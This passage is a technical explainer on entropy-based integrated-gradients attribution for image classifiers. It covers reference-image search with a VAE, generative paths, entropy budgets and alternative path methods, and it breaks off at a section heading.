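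Another problem with a black reference is that a straight path from it gives zero attribution to every pixel that is black in the input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this for class scores with a photograph of a killer whale, where the map from a black image does not highlight the black parts of the whale. The problem can be worse for entropy. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so the gap in the loop of the ambiguous 9 consists of black pixels. If the missing ink is what makes the classifier unsure, a black reference gives zero attribution to the pixels responsible.

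A white reference lets the gap receive attribution, but fully white strokes no longer can. It also doesn't guarantee low entropy, because an all-white image looks like no digit and the classifier may be unsure about it or confidently wrong.

Averaging the black map and the white map removes both blind spots but can create a new one for mid-grey pixels. A mid-grey pixel brightens by half the range on the path from black and darkens by the same amount on the path from white, so its two attributions cancel if the entropy's average gradient for that pixel is the same on both paths. Averaging also does not reduce the reference entropy to zero, because the averaged map totals $H(x)$ minus the mean entropy of the two references.

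A blurred copy of the input at least keeps the layout of the digit. However, blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so the map highlights edges and fine detail more than the inside of a thick stroke. Blurring also doesn't control the entropy, since a light blur may leave the digit as ambiguous as it was and a heavy one turns it into a smudge.

Another option is to use many training images as references and average the resulting maps. These references usually have low entropy, since a good classifier is sure about most of its training images. But a straight path from a 3 to the ambiguous 9 passes through faint overlays of the two digits. The averaged map also compares the input with training digits in general, most of which don't resemble it. Even for class scores, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reaches no conclusion about which reference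 is best.

### The opposite choice for class scores

Some researchers who explain class scores look for high entropy on purpose. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argued that people pick black or random images because these look empty to a person, whereas a reference should be uninformative to the model. A black image is hardly neutral for a classifier that separates black images from white ones. Tan therefore proposed the image with the highest predictive entropy,

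$$x^0 = \arg\max_x H(x)$$

and found it by gradient ascent. The result depends only on the classifier, so one search serves every input.

Tan tested the idea on small artificial datasets in which only certain features determined the label. Integrated gradients came closest to identifying those features when the reference was near the entropy peak. The correct map isn't known for MNIST, so Tan used a vote among several explanation methods as a stand-in. The best reference was almost at the entropy peak for two of the four networks, and shifted towards it without matching it exactly for the other two. The MNIST result is weaker evidence because explanation methods can agree and still be wrong.

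*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) specifies the reference as a prediction instead of an image. The target prediction gives every class the same probability, and the method changes the input step by step until the classifier's prediction approaches that target. This method too explains a class score.

A reference image that gives the classifier no evidence for any class makes sense for explaining a class score, because the map then shows which pixels supply that evidence. The same reference is wrong for entropy, since the map would show how the image removes most of the classifier's uncertainty but not why some remains.

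### The search

Perez and colleagues construct a separate reference for each input. Write $g(z)$ for the image that the decoder produces from a code $z$, $m$ for the number of entries in the code, and $c$ for the class that the classifier predicts for $x$. The search looks for the code that minimises

$$d\big(g(z),\,x\big) + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad f_c\big(g(z)\big) \approx 1$$

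The solution is the reference code $z^0$, and the reference image is $x^0 = g(z^0)$.

The first term, $d$, measures how far the decoded image is from the input. A change that doesn't make the classifier surer only adds to this distance, so the search should tend to leave it out. Ideally, the reference 9 keeps the slant and thickness of the original and differs only in the pixels that make the classifier unsure. On a straight path, pixels that the two images share would then get zero attribution, which is now correct because a digit can have those pixels and still be a clear 9.

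Simple distances measure resemblance only crudely, however. *δ-CLUE* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021), which extends CLUE to return several images the classifier is sure about for each input, showed that such distances work poorly when a digit shifts by as few as five pixels. A search could therefore prefer a 9 with an odd loop in the right place to a better-formed 9 slightly to one side.

The second term keeps the code typical. Half the sum of squares is, apart from a constant, the negative log density of the bell-shaped distribution that VAE training pushes codes towards. Dividing by $m$ stops the term from growing with the number of entries in the code. The term is about 0.5 for a typical code and 2 for a code twice as far from the origin. Without it, the search could reach codes that were rare in the decoder's training, where the classifier might make a very confident prediction about an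 image that isn't a proper digit.

The constraint fixes both the class and the level of certainty. Gradient descent can't easily enforce a constraint like this, so in practice Perez and colleagues replace it with a penalty and minimise

$$d\big(g(z),\,x\big) + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j^2 \;-\; \lambda \log f_c\big(g(z)\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the classifier gives class $c$ a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls to zero. The weight $\lambda$ is a large positive number.

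CLUE's objective uses the entropy instead of the log probability, and this has two drawbacks for finding a reference. Entropy is low for a sure 4 as well as for a sure 9, so minimising it doesn't determine the class. Its gradient is also small near a tie, where many uncertain images are. For the digit with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, widening the 9's lead lowers the entropy at a rate of 0.050 per unit of logit and lowers $-\log f_c$ at a rate of 0.45.

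The paper's pseudocode mistakenly has $z$ inside the penalty instead of the reference code $z^0$. If implemented as printed, the penalty would apply to a different code from the one the search adjusts, so it would not make the reference more certain.

Gradient descent starts from the encoder's mean for $x$, which decodes to an image that already resembles $x$. Antorán and colleagues compared this start with an all-zero code in their own search. On MNIST, both starts removed similar amounts of uncertainty, but starting from the encoder's mean changed the image less. The same advantage appeared on a credit dataset with 23 inputs, but not on their three datasets with fewer inputs.

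### How large to make the penalty

A simplified calculation shows how $\lambda$ controls the remaining doubt. Suppose there are two classes and that each unit of extra lead in the logit, $a$, adds one unit to the first two terms of the objective. The search then minimises

$$a + \lambda \log\!\left(1 + e^{-a}\right)$$

which is lowest where $1 - f_c = 1/\lambda$. A $\lambda$ of 10 therefore stops the search at a probability of 0.9, a $\lambda$ of 100 at 0.99, and a $\lambda$ of 1,000 at 0.999. With a $\lambda$ of 2, the balance point is 0.5, so the search wouldn't make the ambiguous 9 any surer than it already is. Real distances don't grow this steadily, but the penalty always pulls less as the classifier becomes surer, and the last bit of certainty is the hardest to get.

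If $\lambda$ is too small or the search stops early, the reference still has some entropy. With ten classes, the amount depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the nine classes other than the predicted one.

| Probability of predicted class | Entropy in nats if one other class has the rest | Entropy in nats if nine others share it evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.545 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.308 |
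| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.078 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

If the classifier gives the reference image's top class a probability of 0.99 and the rest is spread evenly over the other classes, the reference still has 0.078 nats of entropy. The map leaves that amount unexplained, which is 11% of the ambiguous 9's 0.688 nats. At 0.9, the reference could have 0.545 nats, and the map would account for only about a fifth of the 9's entropy.

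The completeness check doesn't catch this, because the attributions still add up to $H(x) - H(x^0)$. Martino and Tschiatschek's method likewise separates whether the map is complete for the image the search reached from whether that image has the intended prediction. Anyone who publishes an entropy map should report $H(x^0)$ beside it.

The stopping rule should also depend on the classifier's probability. Antorán and colleagues allow at most 35 steps and stop sooner if the objective falls by less than 1% of its starting value three times in a row. This is reasonable for showing a less uncertain image, but a search for a reference could stop under this rule while much of the entropy remains.

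If $\lambda$ is very large, the distance has almost no effect on the search, which then accepts any change that makes the classifier even slightly more certain. It might make the 9 more upright, its stem thicker and its loop rounder, and all of these changes could receive attributions although they had little to do with the original uncertainty. The search may also find an image that exploits a quirk of the classifier, and a very steep penalty can make the steps of gradient descent erratic.

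The best value is therefore the smallest $\lambda$ that reaches the desired certainty. Seldon, a machine-learning software company, describes in its documentation a practical way to tune the weight in a similar search. The procedure first tries widely spaced values, from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-10}$, to find the range in which solutions exist, and then repeatedly halves that range. Seldon's weight appears to multiply the distance, so the procedure looks for the largest value that still satisfies the constraint. For Perez and colleagues' objective, it would look for the smallest.

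A weight that works for one dataset may not suit another. Antorán and colleagues, who also apply the weight to the distance, needed one at least eight times as large for MNIST as for any of their tabular datasets, because so many pixels in the digit images are always black.

### A sure 9 or a sure 4

Perez and colleagues always use the predicted class for the reference. When two classes are almost tied, this choice can determine what the map shows.

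In an invented example, the classifier gives a digit a probability of 0.49 of being a 9 and 0.48 of being a 4, with the remaining 0.03 spread evenly over the other eight digits. The entropy of this prediction is 0.869 nats. The digit's loop has a gap at the top, which suggests a 4, but the ends beside the gap curve towards each other, which suggests a 9.

The predicted class is 9, and filling the gap is probably the easiest way to make the classifier sure of it. The path from this reference to the input reopens the gap, so the pixels there get nearly all the attribution. To make the classifier sure of a 4, the search would more likely leave the gap alone and straighten the curved ends. The path from that reference bends the ends back, so the attribution goes to the curves. If the classifier gives each reference's class a probability of 0.999 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes,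 each map totals 0.859 nats.

Both maps are complete, but they attribute the uncertainty to different strokes. The first explains why the digit isn't clearly a 9, and the second explains why it isn't clearly a 4. Someone who saw only the first might conclude that the curved ends didn't contribute to the uncertainty. The choice between the maps also depends on a 0.01 difference in probability, which retraining the classifier could easily reverse.

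When the top classes are this close, it is better to show both maps side by side, each labelled with the class of its reference. The second map takes one more search and one more integration. Adding the maps would count the uncertainty twice, giving 1.718 nats for an image that has 0.869. Averaging them would keep the total at 0.859 but hide the fact that they use references from different classes.

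The second map becomes harder to interpret as the gap between the classes widens. Suppose the classifier assigns an image probabilities of 0.9 for 9 and 0.1 for 4, so the entropy is 0.325 nats. Any path to it from an image the classifier is sure is a 4 has to pass through a tie for the most likely class, where the entropy is at least 0.693 nats. The map would then combine a large rise in entropy with a large fall, and a pixel could get a negative share for reducing uncertainty that arose only along the path. This hardly matters for the digit with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.48, because the path from a sure 4 ends just past the tie.

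The two references may also lie at different distances from the input. In one example from Ley and colleagues, turning an uncertain digit into a 2 that the classifier was sure about took smaller changes than turning it into a 9 or 4 classified with equal confidence. A much more distant reference adds more unrelated changes to the map, so it helps to report each reference's distance.

A third kind of reference could separate uncertainty between the top two classes from the rest of the uncertainty. Martino and Tschiatschek mention that a reference for class scores could be a tie between two chosen classes. An even tie between 9 and 4 has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so an entropy map starting from that tie would total 0.176 nats for the invented digit. It would show which pixels make the classifier assign probability to the other eight digits, which neither of the first two maps isolates.

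### Restarting the search

Even with the class fixed, the search can lead to different reference images. Gradient descent stops at a local minimum, where every small change to the code makes the objective worse, and there may be several. For example, the search could turn a digit whose loop has a gap into a clear 9 by joining the two ends or by drawing a smaller loop inside the old one. Ley and colleagues ran searches from many starting points for eight very uncertain MNIST digits and found different solutions both within the same class and across classes.

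We can check whether this affects a particular map by restarting the search several times, each time from the encoder's mean plus a little random noise. Antorán and colleagues used noise with a scale of 0.15, which they found to be a good compromise between speed and variety. If that figure is a standard deviation, the noise moves a code of 20 numbers by about 0.67, while a typical code lies about 4.5 from the origin.

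CLUE's results varied considerably between restarts. Five searches for each of 11 uncertain digits produced images of different classes, which removed different amounts of uncertainty. In a few cases the search barely lowered the uncertainty, which the CLUE paper attributes to an unlucky starting point. Results should vary less when the objective fixes the class, which CLUE leaves open, but a search can fail with either method.

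After each restart, the first check should be the classifier's probability for class $c$. If it is too low, the run should be dropped, because its map would leave out part of the entropy. The maps from the remaining references are easier to compare by summing attributions over whole strokes than pixel by pixel. If the attribution to the gap is between 0.5 and 0.6 nats in all ten runs, the result doesn't depend on the exact start, but if it is 0.6 in five runs and 0.1 in the other five, a single map would be misleading.

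In that case, a run that ends with a clearly lower objective value has found a better reference by the method's own standard. If the values are nearly equal, the method provides no basis for preferring either reference, and both maps belong in the explanation. Their average would have the right total, but it might suggest that the digit needs two different repairs to its loop when either would do.

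Stable results across restarts are limited evidence. Restarts with little noise explore only the codes near the original start, and Ley and colleagues typically found one class when they confined the search to a small region, but several when they widened it. More noise makes the test stricter but also leads to references further from the input. Every restart also uses the same classifier, decoder and distance, so a fault in any of them can produce the same wrong map every time.

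## Building the path and computing the map

After finding a reference image, the method builds a path from it to the input. The simplest path is the straight line used in integrated gradients, along which every pixel changes at a steady rate. Suppose the clean 9's stem is two pixels to the left of the ambiguous digit's stem. A row of pixels across the stem might have brightness values of 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 in the reference and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 in the input. Halfway along the straight line, the row is 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, so the digit has two faint stems. A realistic halfway digit would have one bright stem in the middle, with the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Perez and colleagues use the decoder to produce images of that kind.

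### What goes wrong on a straight line

The training images contain no digits with two faint stems, so training does not constrain the classifier's output on such an image or the gradient of that output's entropy.

The gradient on a straight line can also be much larger than the rate at which the class score changes along that line. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found that it was larger by an order of magnitude, so most of the gradient pointed in directions that hardly affected the score on that path.

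Those directions still affect the map, because a path method multiplies each pixel's gradient by its change in brightness. Suppose two pixels both brighten by 0.1 during one stretch of the path, with entropy gradients of 5.1 and −4.9 nats per unit of brightness. Their shares are 0.51 and −0.49 nats, although the entropy rises by only 0.02 nats. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the line are often correlated, so this noise builds up, whereas it would tend to average out if the gradients were unrelated.

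Another cause is that a straight line adds fine texture at the same rate as broad shapes. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this causes erratic gradients early in the path, because deep networks are very sensitive to small, fine-grained changes.

How much this matters depends on the distance between the two images. Perez and colleagues think a straight path from their reference is unlikely to leave the distribution on simple greyscale images, because the reference is so close to the input. In their tests, such paths did fairly well on those images and worse on colour photographs of faces. A likely reason is that the reference comes from a decoder, which can't reproduce some of the input's detail, such as skin texture. The straight path has to add this missing detail, which covers the whole image in a photograph,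 while it changes the features that make the classifier unsure.

Some independent evidence supports keeping to realistic images. Researchers often picture these as a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, inside the space of all possible images. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and Akata (2022) used VAEs to estimate this surface for five kinds of images, including MNIST digits and chest X-rays. Attribution maps that aligned more closely with directions along the surface tended to look more structured. A structured map can still be wrong, and they propose alignment only as a necessary condition.

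### The second code

The generative path needs a code at each end. The reference search supplies $z^0$. For the other end, Perez and colleagues minimise the same objective without the penalty for doubt:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z\left[d\big(g(z),\,x\big) + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j^2\right]$$

As before, $g$ is the decoder and $m$ is the number of entries in the code. For the distance $d$, Perez and colleagues suggest either the mean absolute difference between pixels or their cross-entropy, which treats each brightness as a probability. Gradient descent starts from the encoder's mean for $x$ and produces $\hat z$, which decodes to the reconstruction $\hat x = g(\hat z)$.

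This second search is useful because gradient descent can usually find a better code for a particular image than the encoder's mean. The mean already decodes to something like $x$, but the encoder learned to give codes that are good on average. The search also makes the two ends of the path comparable. Both codes minimise the same distance and the same penalty on unusual codes, so they should differ mainly because one of them has to decode to an image the classifier is sure about. If the path ended at the encoder's mean, part of the difference between the codes would come from the reference search having improved the reconstruction.

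In symbols, the generative path is

$$x(\alpha) = g\big(z^0 + \alpha(\hat z - z^0)\big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

No code on this line is further from the origin than the line's more distant end. This keeps the path out of the remote parts of latent space, but there can also be gaps closer to the origin. Antorán and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST with two-dimensional codes so that they could plot the whole latent space. The codes for each digit formed a cluster, and codes between the clusters decoded to poor digits that left the classifier uncertain.

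An ambiguous digit's code may well lie near the edge of a cluster. A path from a confidently classified 9 would then move outwards and stop there, and the entropy would rise fairly steadily. If the path instead crosses a gap to the other side, the entropy rises above its final value and falls again, which can give some pixels large shares of opposite sign. Plotting the entropy of the decoded images against $\alpha$ reveals such a peak, and looking at the images shows whether they are still digits.

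### From a step in latent space to a share for each pixel

On any path, a pixel's attribution is the integral of its entropy gradient times its rate of change. Here the pixel changes because the code changes, so its rate comes from the chain rule. Each code entry moves at the constant rate $\hat z_j - z_j^0$, which gives

$$\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_j}\,\big(\hat z_j - z_j^0\big)$$

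Substituting this into the integral and moving the constants outside gives the formula that Perez and colleagues publish:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(\hat z_j - z_j^0\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\big(x(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_j}\,d\alpha$$

The formula seems to require a separate integral for every pair of a pixel and a code entry. But the entropy gradient doesn't depend on $j$, so the sum can go back inside the integral, where it is simply the velocity of pixel $i$:

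$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\big(x(\alpha)\big)\,v_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha, \qquad v(\alpha) = J(\alpha)\,\big(\hat z - z^0\big)$$

The matrix $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, which has a row for each pixel value and a column for each code entry. For the face photographs, it has 49,152 rows and 256 columns, or about 12.6 million entries at every point on the path. Deep-learning software can calculate the product of the Jacobian and a vector without computing each entry, using about as much computation as a few runs of the decoder.

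For example, consider a pixel in the gap of the ambiguous 9 and a code with only two entries. Suppose the pixel's brightness changes by −0.6 per unit of the first entry and by 0.2 per unit of the second, and the entries differ by 0.9 and 0.5 between the two codes. The pixel's velocity is then −0.54 + 0.10 = −0.44, so it darkens as the gap opens. If the entropy gradient at that point is −0.5 nats per unit of brightness, the pixel's attribution grows by 0.22 nats per unit of $\alpha$, and a step of 0.02 adds 0.0044 nats. The attribution is positive because darkening this pixel makes the classifier less sure.

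Summing the same terms over pixels instead of code entries would give each code entry a share of the entropy, and these shares would add up to the same total. They would be hard to use because the entries of a VAE's code rarely correspond to anything a person could name.

The decoder keeps the velocity along the surface of images it can produce, but the entropy gradient can also have a large component pointing away from that surface. This component doesn't change the total, because its products with the velocity sum to zero, but it can add large positive and negative amounts to individual pixels. The two pixels' shares of 0.51 and −0.49 nats could therefore occur on a generative path too. The method relies on the classifier's gradients being more closely aligned with the surface at realistic images, which is plausible but not guaranteed. Bordt and colleagues found that good accuracy on new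 images doesn't by itself align a network's gradients with the surface.

### The residual segment and the full algorithm

Perez and colleagues use the residual segment to cover the gap between the reconstruction and the input. Its attributions are ordinary integrated gradients with the reconstruction as the reference:

$$\phi_i^{\text{res}} = (x_i - \hat x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\big(\hat x + \beta(x - \hat x)\big)\,d\beta$$

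The published formula and pseudocode leave out the residual segment for simplicity, so implementing either one gives a map that adds up to $H(\hat x) - H(x^0)$ instead of $H(x) - H(x^0)$. The version below includes this segment and applies the certainty penalty to the reference code, as the method requires. It uses $K$ steps on each part of the path.

```
c     = most probable class in f(x)
z0    = code that minimises d(g(z), x) + mean(z²)/2 − λ log f_c(g(z))
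z_hat = code that minimises d(g(z), x) + mean(z²)/2
        (both searches start from the encoder's mean for x)
x0    = g(z0)
x_hat = g(z_hat)

phi_path = 0 and phi_res = 0 for every pixel

for k = 0, 1, ..., K:
    a = k / K
    w = 1/(2K) if k is 0 or K, otherwise 1/K

    # generative path
    y = g(z0 + a (z_hat − z0))
    v = J(z_hat − z0) at this point
    phi_path = phi_path + w × gradient of H at y × v

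    # residual segment
    y = x_hat + a (x − x_hat)
    phi_res = phi_res + w × gradient of H at y × (x − x_hat)

check that sum(phi_path) ≈ H(x_hat) − H(x0)
check that sum(phi_res)  ≈ H(x) − H(x_hat)

return phi_path, phi_res, H(x0), H(x_hat), H(x)
```

The products in the loop are pixel by pixel, and the full map is `phi_path + phi_res`. Checking the two sums separately is stricter than checking only their total, because an error on the generative path could cancel an error on the residual segment.

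Displaying the two maps separately is also useful. The residual contains the details that the decoder can't reproduce, so its attributions may be noisier than those of the generative path. If the combined map has specks all over the background, the separate maps show which part of the path they came from.

### How many steps, and what they cost

The loop uses trapezoidal-rule weights. Perez and colleagues use 50 steps for greyscale images and 25 for the larger photographs, which is plenty for a smooth function. In the two-pixel example, doubling the steps from four to eight cut the error to about a quarter. If each further doubling does the same, the error would be around 0.0006 nats with 25 steps and 0.0002 with 50.

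Real classifiers are less smooth. The gradient can jump whenever a ReLU unit switches on or off, and the error then shrinks more slowly and less predictably as steps are added. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses 200 steps for every path method tested on photographs. In their experiments, Perez and colleagues used the fewest steps for face images, although the gradients there are probably the roughest.

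A simple test is to double the number of steps and compare both the maps and the totals, since the total may stop changing before the map does.

Most of the computation goes into gradients of the classifier. Perez and colleagues run both searches until they converge. If the search for the reference took 35 steps, the limit that Antorán and colleagues set for CLUE, it would need 35 classifier gradients. The search for the reconstruction needs none because it uses only the decoder. With 50 steps on each part of the path, there are 101 distinct images, since the two parts share the reconstruction. Each image needs one gradient, so the total would be 136, compared with 51 for integrated gradients with 50 steps.

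The searches have to run one step at a time, but a graphics processor can handle many of the images on the path at once because they don't depend on one another. Restarting the search repeats everything except the reconstruction and the residual segment. The VAE is trained separately, and only once. Perez and colleagues trained theirs for 50 passes through the data on MNIST and 100 on the faces.

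### The entropy budget

The entropies of the input, the reconstruction and the reference show how much of the uncertainty each part of the path explains. Suppose an image has an entropy of 0.90 nats, its reconstruction 0.30 and its reference 0.03. The generative path explains only 0.27 nats, or 30% of the uncertainty. The residual segment explains 0.60 nats, and the other 0.03 remains in the reference.

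The completeness check would pass, because the two parts add up to 0.87 nats as they should. Yet most of the map would come from a short straight line in pixel space, which is the kind of path the method was designed to avoid. If the programmer had left out the residual segment, the map might look cleaner, but it would omit two thirds of the uncertainty. Different reconstructions of the same image would give very different budgets:

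| Entropy of reconstruction | Generative path | Residual segment | Left in reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 1.05 | 1.02 | −0.15 | 0.03 |

The method needs the case in the middle row. In the last row, the reconstruction is more uncertain than the input, perhaps because the decoder has blurred a stroke, so the residual segment has to subtract some of the uncertainty.

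Perez and colleagues report no significant difference in entropy or class scores between reconstructions and originals, though they don't say how large the differences were. Antorán and colleagues, however, found that just encoding and decoding uncertain MNIST digits with a low-capacity VAE removed much of their entropy. CLUE's explanations then highlighted whatever the VAE had failed to reproduce, which had little to do with the classifier's uncertainty. VAEs with more capacity preserved more of the entropy, and datasets with more inputs needed larger latent spaces.

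These findings are compatible, since the VAEs differed in size and design. But they mean that a good result with one VAE doesn't guarantee one with another. Perez and colleagues also tested several latent sizes, but reported benchmark scores for them rather than the entropy of the reconstructions.

Reconstruction is likely to cause trouble for the very images that need explaining. A VAE learns to reproduce typical images, and the penalty on unusual codes makes its reconstructions more typical still. But a classifier is often unsure because an image has an untypical feature, such as a stray mark or an oddly placed stroke. If the decoder leaves that feature out, the reconstruction is a clearer digit than the input, and the uncertainty moves into the residual. An average gap over the whole test set could hide this because most test images are ordinary, so the gap has to be checked for each image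 that gets a map.

It is also useful to compare the class probabilities of $x$ and $\hat x$, because similar entropies can have different causes. If the input is split between 4 and 9 and the reconstruction between 7 and 9, the budget can still show a small residual, even though the generative path explains confusion with the wrong digit. The sum of the absolute values of the residual attributions is useful too, because large attributions of opposite sign can cancel and leave a net residual near zero.

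When the residual is large, the best remedy is a VAE that reproduces the images more faithfully. Antorán and colleagues note that training one doesn't require labels, so it can use many more images than the classifier was trained on. Perez and colleagues concede that a VAE isn't the best model for sharp images, but they prefer it to a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that tries to detect fakes. They argue that GANs can be unstable to train and that finding a reference image with one is infeasible. Antorán and colleagues, however, think a model without an encoder could work for CLUE, given a suitable way to choose the starting code.

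*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the mismatch by training the classifier on the VAE's reconstructions instead of the original images. That is reasonable in a study of attribution methods, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why an existing classifier is unsure, because the map explains a different classifier.

### Separate maps for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

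With a set of $M$ models, the same path can provide a map for each kind of uncertainty. As before, $f^{(m)}$ is the prediction of model $m$ and $\bar f$ is the mean prediction. In the supplement to their paper, Perez and colleagues give the attribution of the total uncertainty as

$$\phi_i^{\text{total}} = -\int_0^1 \sum_c \big(1 + \log \bar f_c\big)\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial f_c^{(m)}}{\partial x_i}\right) v_i\,d\alpha$$

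and the attribution of the aleatoric part as

$$\phi_i^{\text{aleatoric}} = -\int_0^1 \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_c \big(1 + \log f_c^{(m)}\big)\,\frac{\partial f_c^{(m)}}{\partial x_i}\, v_i\,d\alpha$$

The total map averages the models' probabilities before taking the logarithm, because it explains the entropy of the mean prediction. The aleatoric map works out each model's entropy gradient separately and averages those. The difference between the two, the epistemic map, simplifies to

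$$\phi_i^{\text{epistemic}} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_c \log\frac{f_c^{(m)}}{\bar f_c}\;\frac{\partial f_c^{(m)}}{\partial x_i}\, v_i\,d\alpha$$

If all the models agree at some point on the path, every ratio inside the logarithm is 1, so that point adds nothing to the epistemic map.

One reference image is enough for all three maps. Neither part of the uncertainty can be negative, so if the total is close to zero at the reference, both parts are too. The search needs to use the mean prediction, since a single model's prediction could be confident for an image on which the other models' predictions differ.

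Individual pixels can still have negative epistemic attributions. Suppose a pixel has a total share of 0.10 nats and an aleatoric share of 0.14 nats. Its epistemic share is then −0.04 nats, so its change along the path made the models' predictions less certain on average but brought them slightly closer together. A map of absolute values would hide whether a pixel increased or reduced the disagreement between models.

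The entropy budget should also cover aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. For example, if an input has 0.50 nats of aleatoric and 0.40 nats of epistemic uncertainty, and its reconstruction has 0.50 and 0.10, the generative path could explain nearly all of the aleatoric uncertainty but only about a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty. Such a gap is quite likely, because models tend to disagree about features that were rare in training, and a VAE tends to lose the same features.

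The separate maps take more computation because they require a gradient from every model at every point on the path. With the 300 sets of weights that Antorán and colleagues stored, the 101 images on the two parts of the path would require 30,300 gradients. A smaller random sample of the weights would reduce the computation but add noise, especially to the epistemic map, which is the difference between two estimates. Perez and colleagues show examples of the separate maps for MNIST digits, but their benchmark covers only the total entropy.

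### Other paths

The generative path is one of several alternatives to the straight line. Perez and colleagues adapted some of them to entropy, while the others were proposed for explaining class scores.

| Path | How the image changes | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Every pixel at a steady rate | Class scores, entropy |
| Blur | From blurred to sharp | Class scores, entropy |
| Guided | Pixels with small gradients first | Class scores, entropy |
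| Generative | Straight line between two codes | Entropy |
| Spectral | Largest components of the difference first | Class scores |
| Manifold-aligned guided | Guided path built in latent space | Class scores |
| Geodesic | Shortest curve of decoded images | Class scores |
| Diffusion | Through images from a diffusion model | Class scores |

A blur path must start at a blurred copy of the input, so it can't start at an image for which the classifier's predictive entropy is low. Perez and colleagues chose the amount of blur that maximized the classifier's average entropy. The map's total is then usually negative, as with a black reference. Their comparison therefore tests the starting image as much as the path.

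The spectral path of Kim and colleagues can start from any image. It treats the difference between that image and the input as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to split it into simple patterns. The path adds the patterns that account for the most difference first, which in natural photographs usually means broad shapes before fine texture. An overlap setting controls how strictly the patterns follow one another. Kim and colleagues use 0.4, and a setting of 1 gives the straight line. They prove that this order is the best for approximating the difference with few patterns, but say that this doesn't make the map more faithful to the classifier.

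The spectral path is attractive partly because it needs no generative model. This advantage is smaller for entropy, because finding the reference already requires such a model. An ambiguous 9 may also differ from a clean one by only a few pixels around a gap, which leaves little broad structure for the path to introduce first.

Guided integrated gradients, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, computes the gradient before each step and, among the pixels that have not reached their final values, moves only the 10% where the gradient is smallest. This is meant to change most pixels with little effect on the classifier's output. Perez and colleagues applied the same rule to the entropy gradient, with 50 steps.

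For the original two-pixel classifier, a guided path that moves one pixel at a time would change $x_2$ first, because its gradient is always a third the size of $x_1$'s. The share of $x_2$ is then −0.073 nats, compared with −0.302 on the straight line. The guided map has less cancellation, but it makes $x_2$ seem almost irrelevant.

Moving some pixels before others also produces unrealistic images, such as a digit with half of its strokes changed. Kapishnikov and colleagues can limit this by making the path pass through chosen points on the straight line, called anchors, but adding anchors makes the path more likely to pick up that line's noisy gradients. Zaher and colleagues warn that a guided path may stray towards adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Each step also depends on the one before, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel.

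*Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) combines guided and generative paths. The method builds the path in the latent space of a VAE so that the guided steps stay closer to realistic images. It is probably the easiest of the newer methods to adapt to entropy, since it uses the same kind of generator as Perez and colleagues.

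The geodesic path of Zaher and colleagues also runs through a VAE's latent space but doesn't have to be straight there. It minimises

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \left\|\frac{dx}{d\alpha}\right\|^2 d\alpha$$

over all the curves between two codes. The solution is the curve whose decoded images change as little as possible in total, at a constant rate. The constant rate spreads the steps evenly but doesn't affect the exact attributions, which depend only on the route. In tests on class scores, these paths gave cleaner maps and made it harder for an attacker to manipulate a map with small changes to the image.

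For entropy, the two codes are usually close together, so the straight latent line may already be near the geodesic and the improvement could be small. Minimising the total change also doesn't directly rule out implausible images, because a short curve can still cross a gap between clusters. Optimising the whole curve as well as its ends also takes more computation.

*Denoising Diffusion Path* (2024) replaces the VAE with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. As in the work of Perez and colleagues, the purpose is to keep images along the path close to the training data. Diffusion models generally produce sharper images than VAEs, which might reduce the residual, but an entropy version would still need a way to find a reference that the classifier classifies with high confidence.

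In the entropy-regularised method of Myana and colleagues, entropy measures how evenly each step's credit is spread over the pixels, not the classifier's uncertainty. The method keeps the straight path and uses positive weights to divide each step's change in output among the pixels. Applied to predictive entropy, it would satisfy completeness but give every pixel the same sign at each step, so it couldn't show one pixel raising the uncertainty while another lowered it. It would also give a small share of the credit to pixels that the classifier ignores.

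*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attributions in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) aims for clear maps by searching for a path that concentrates the attribution on a few indispensable features. For entropy, such a path could hide real causes. If a digit is ambiguous because of both a gap in its loop and a bend in its stem, this path might assign nearly all the uncertainty to one of them, and the map would still add up to the correct total.

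## Testing the map by blurring pixels

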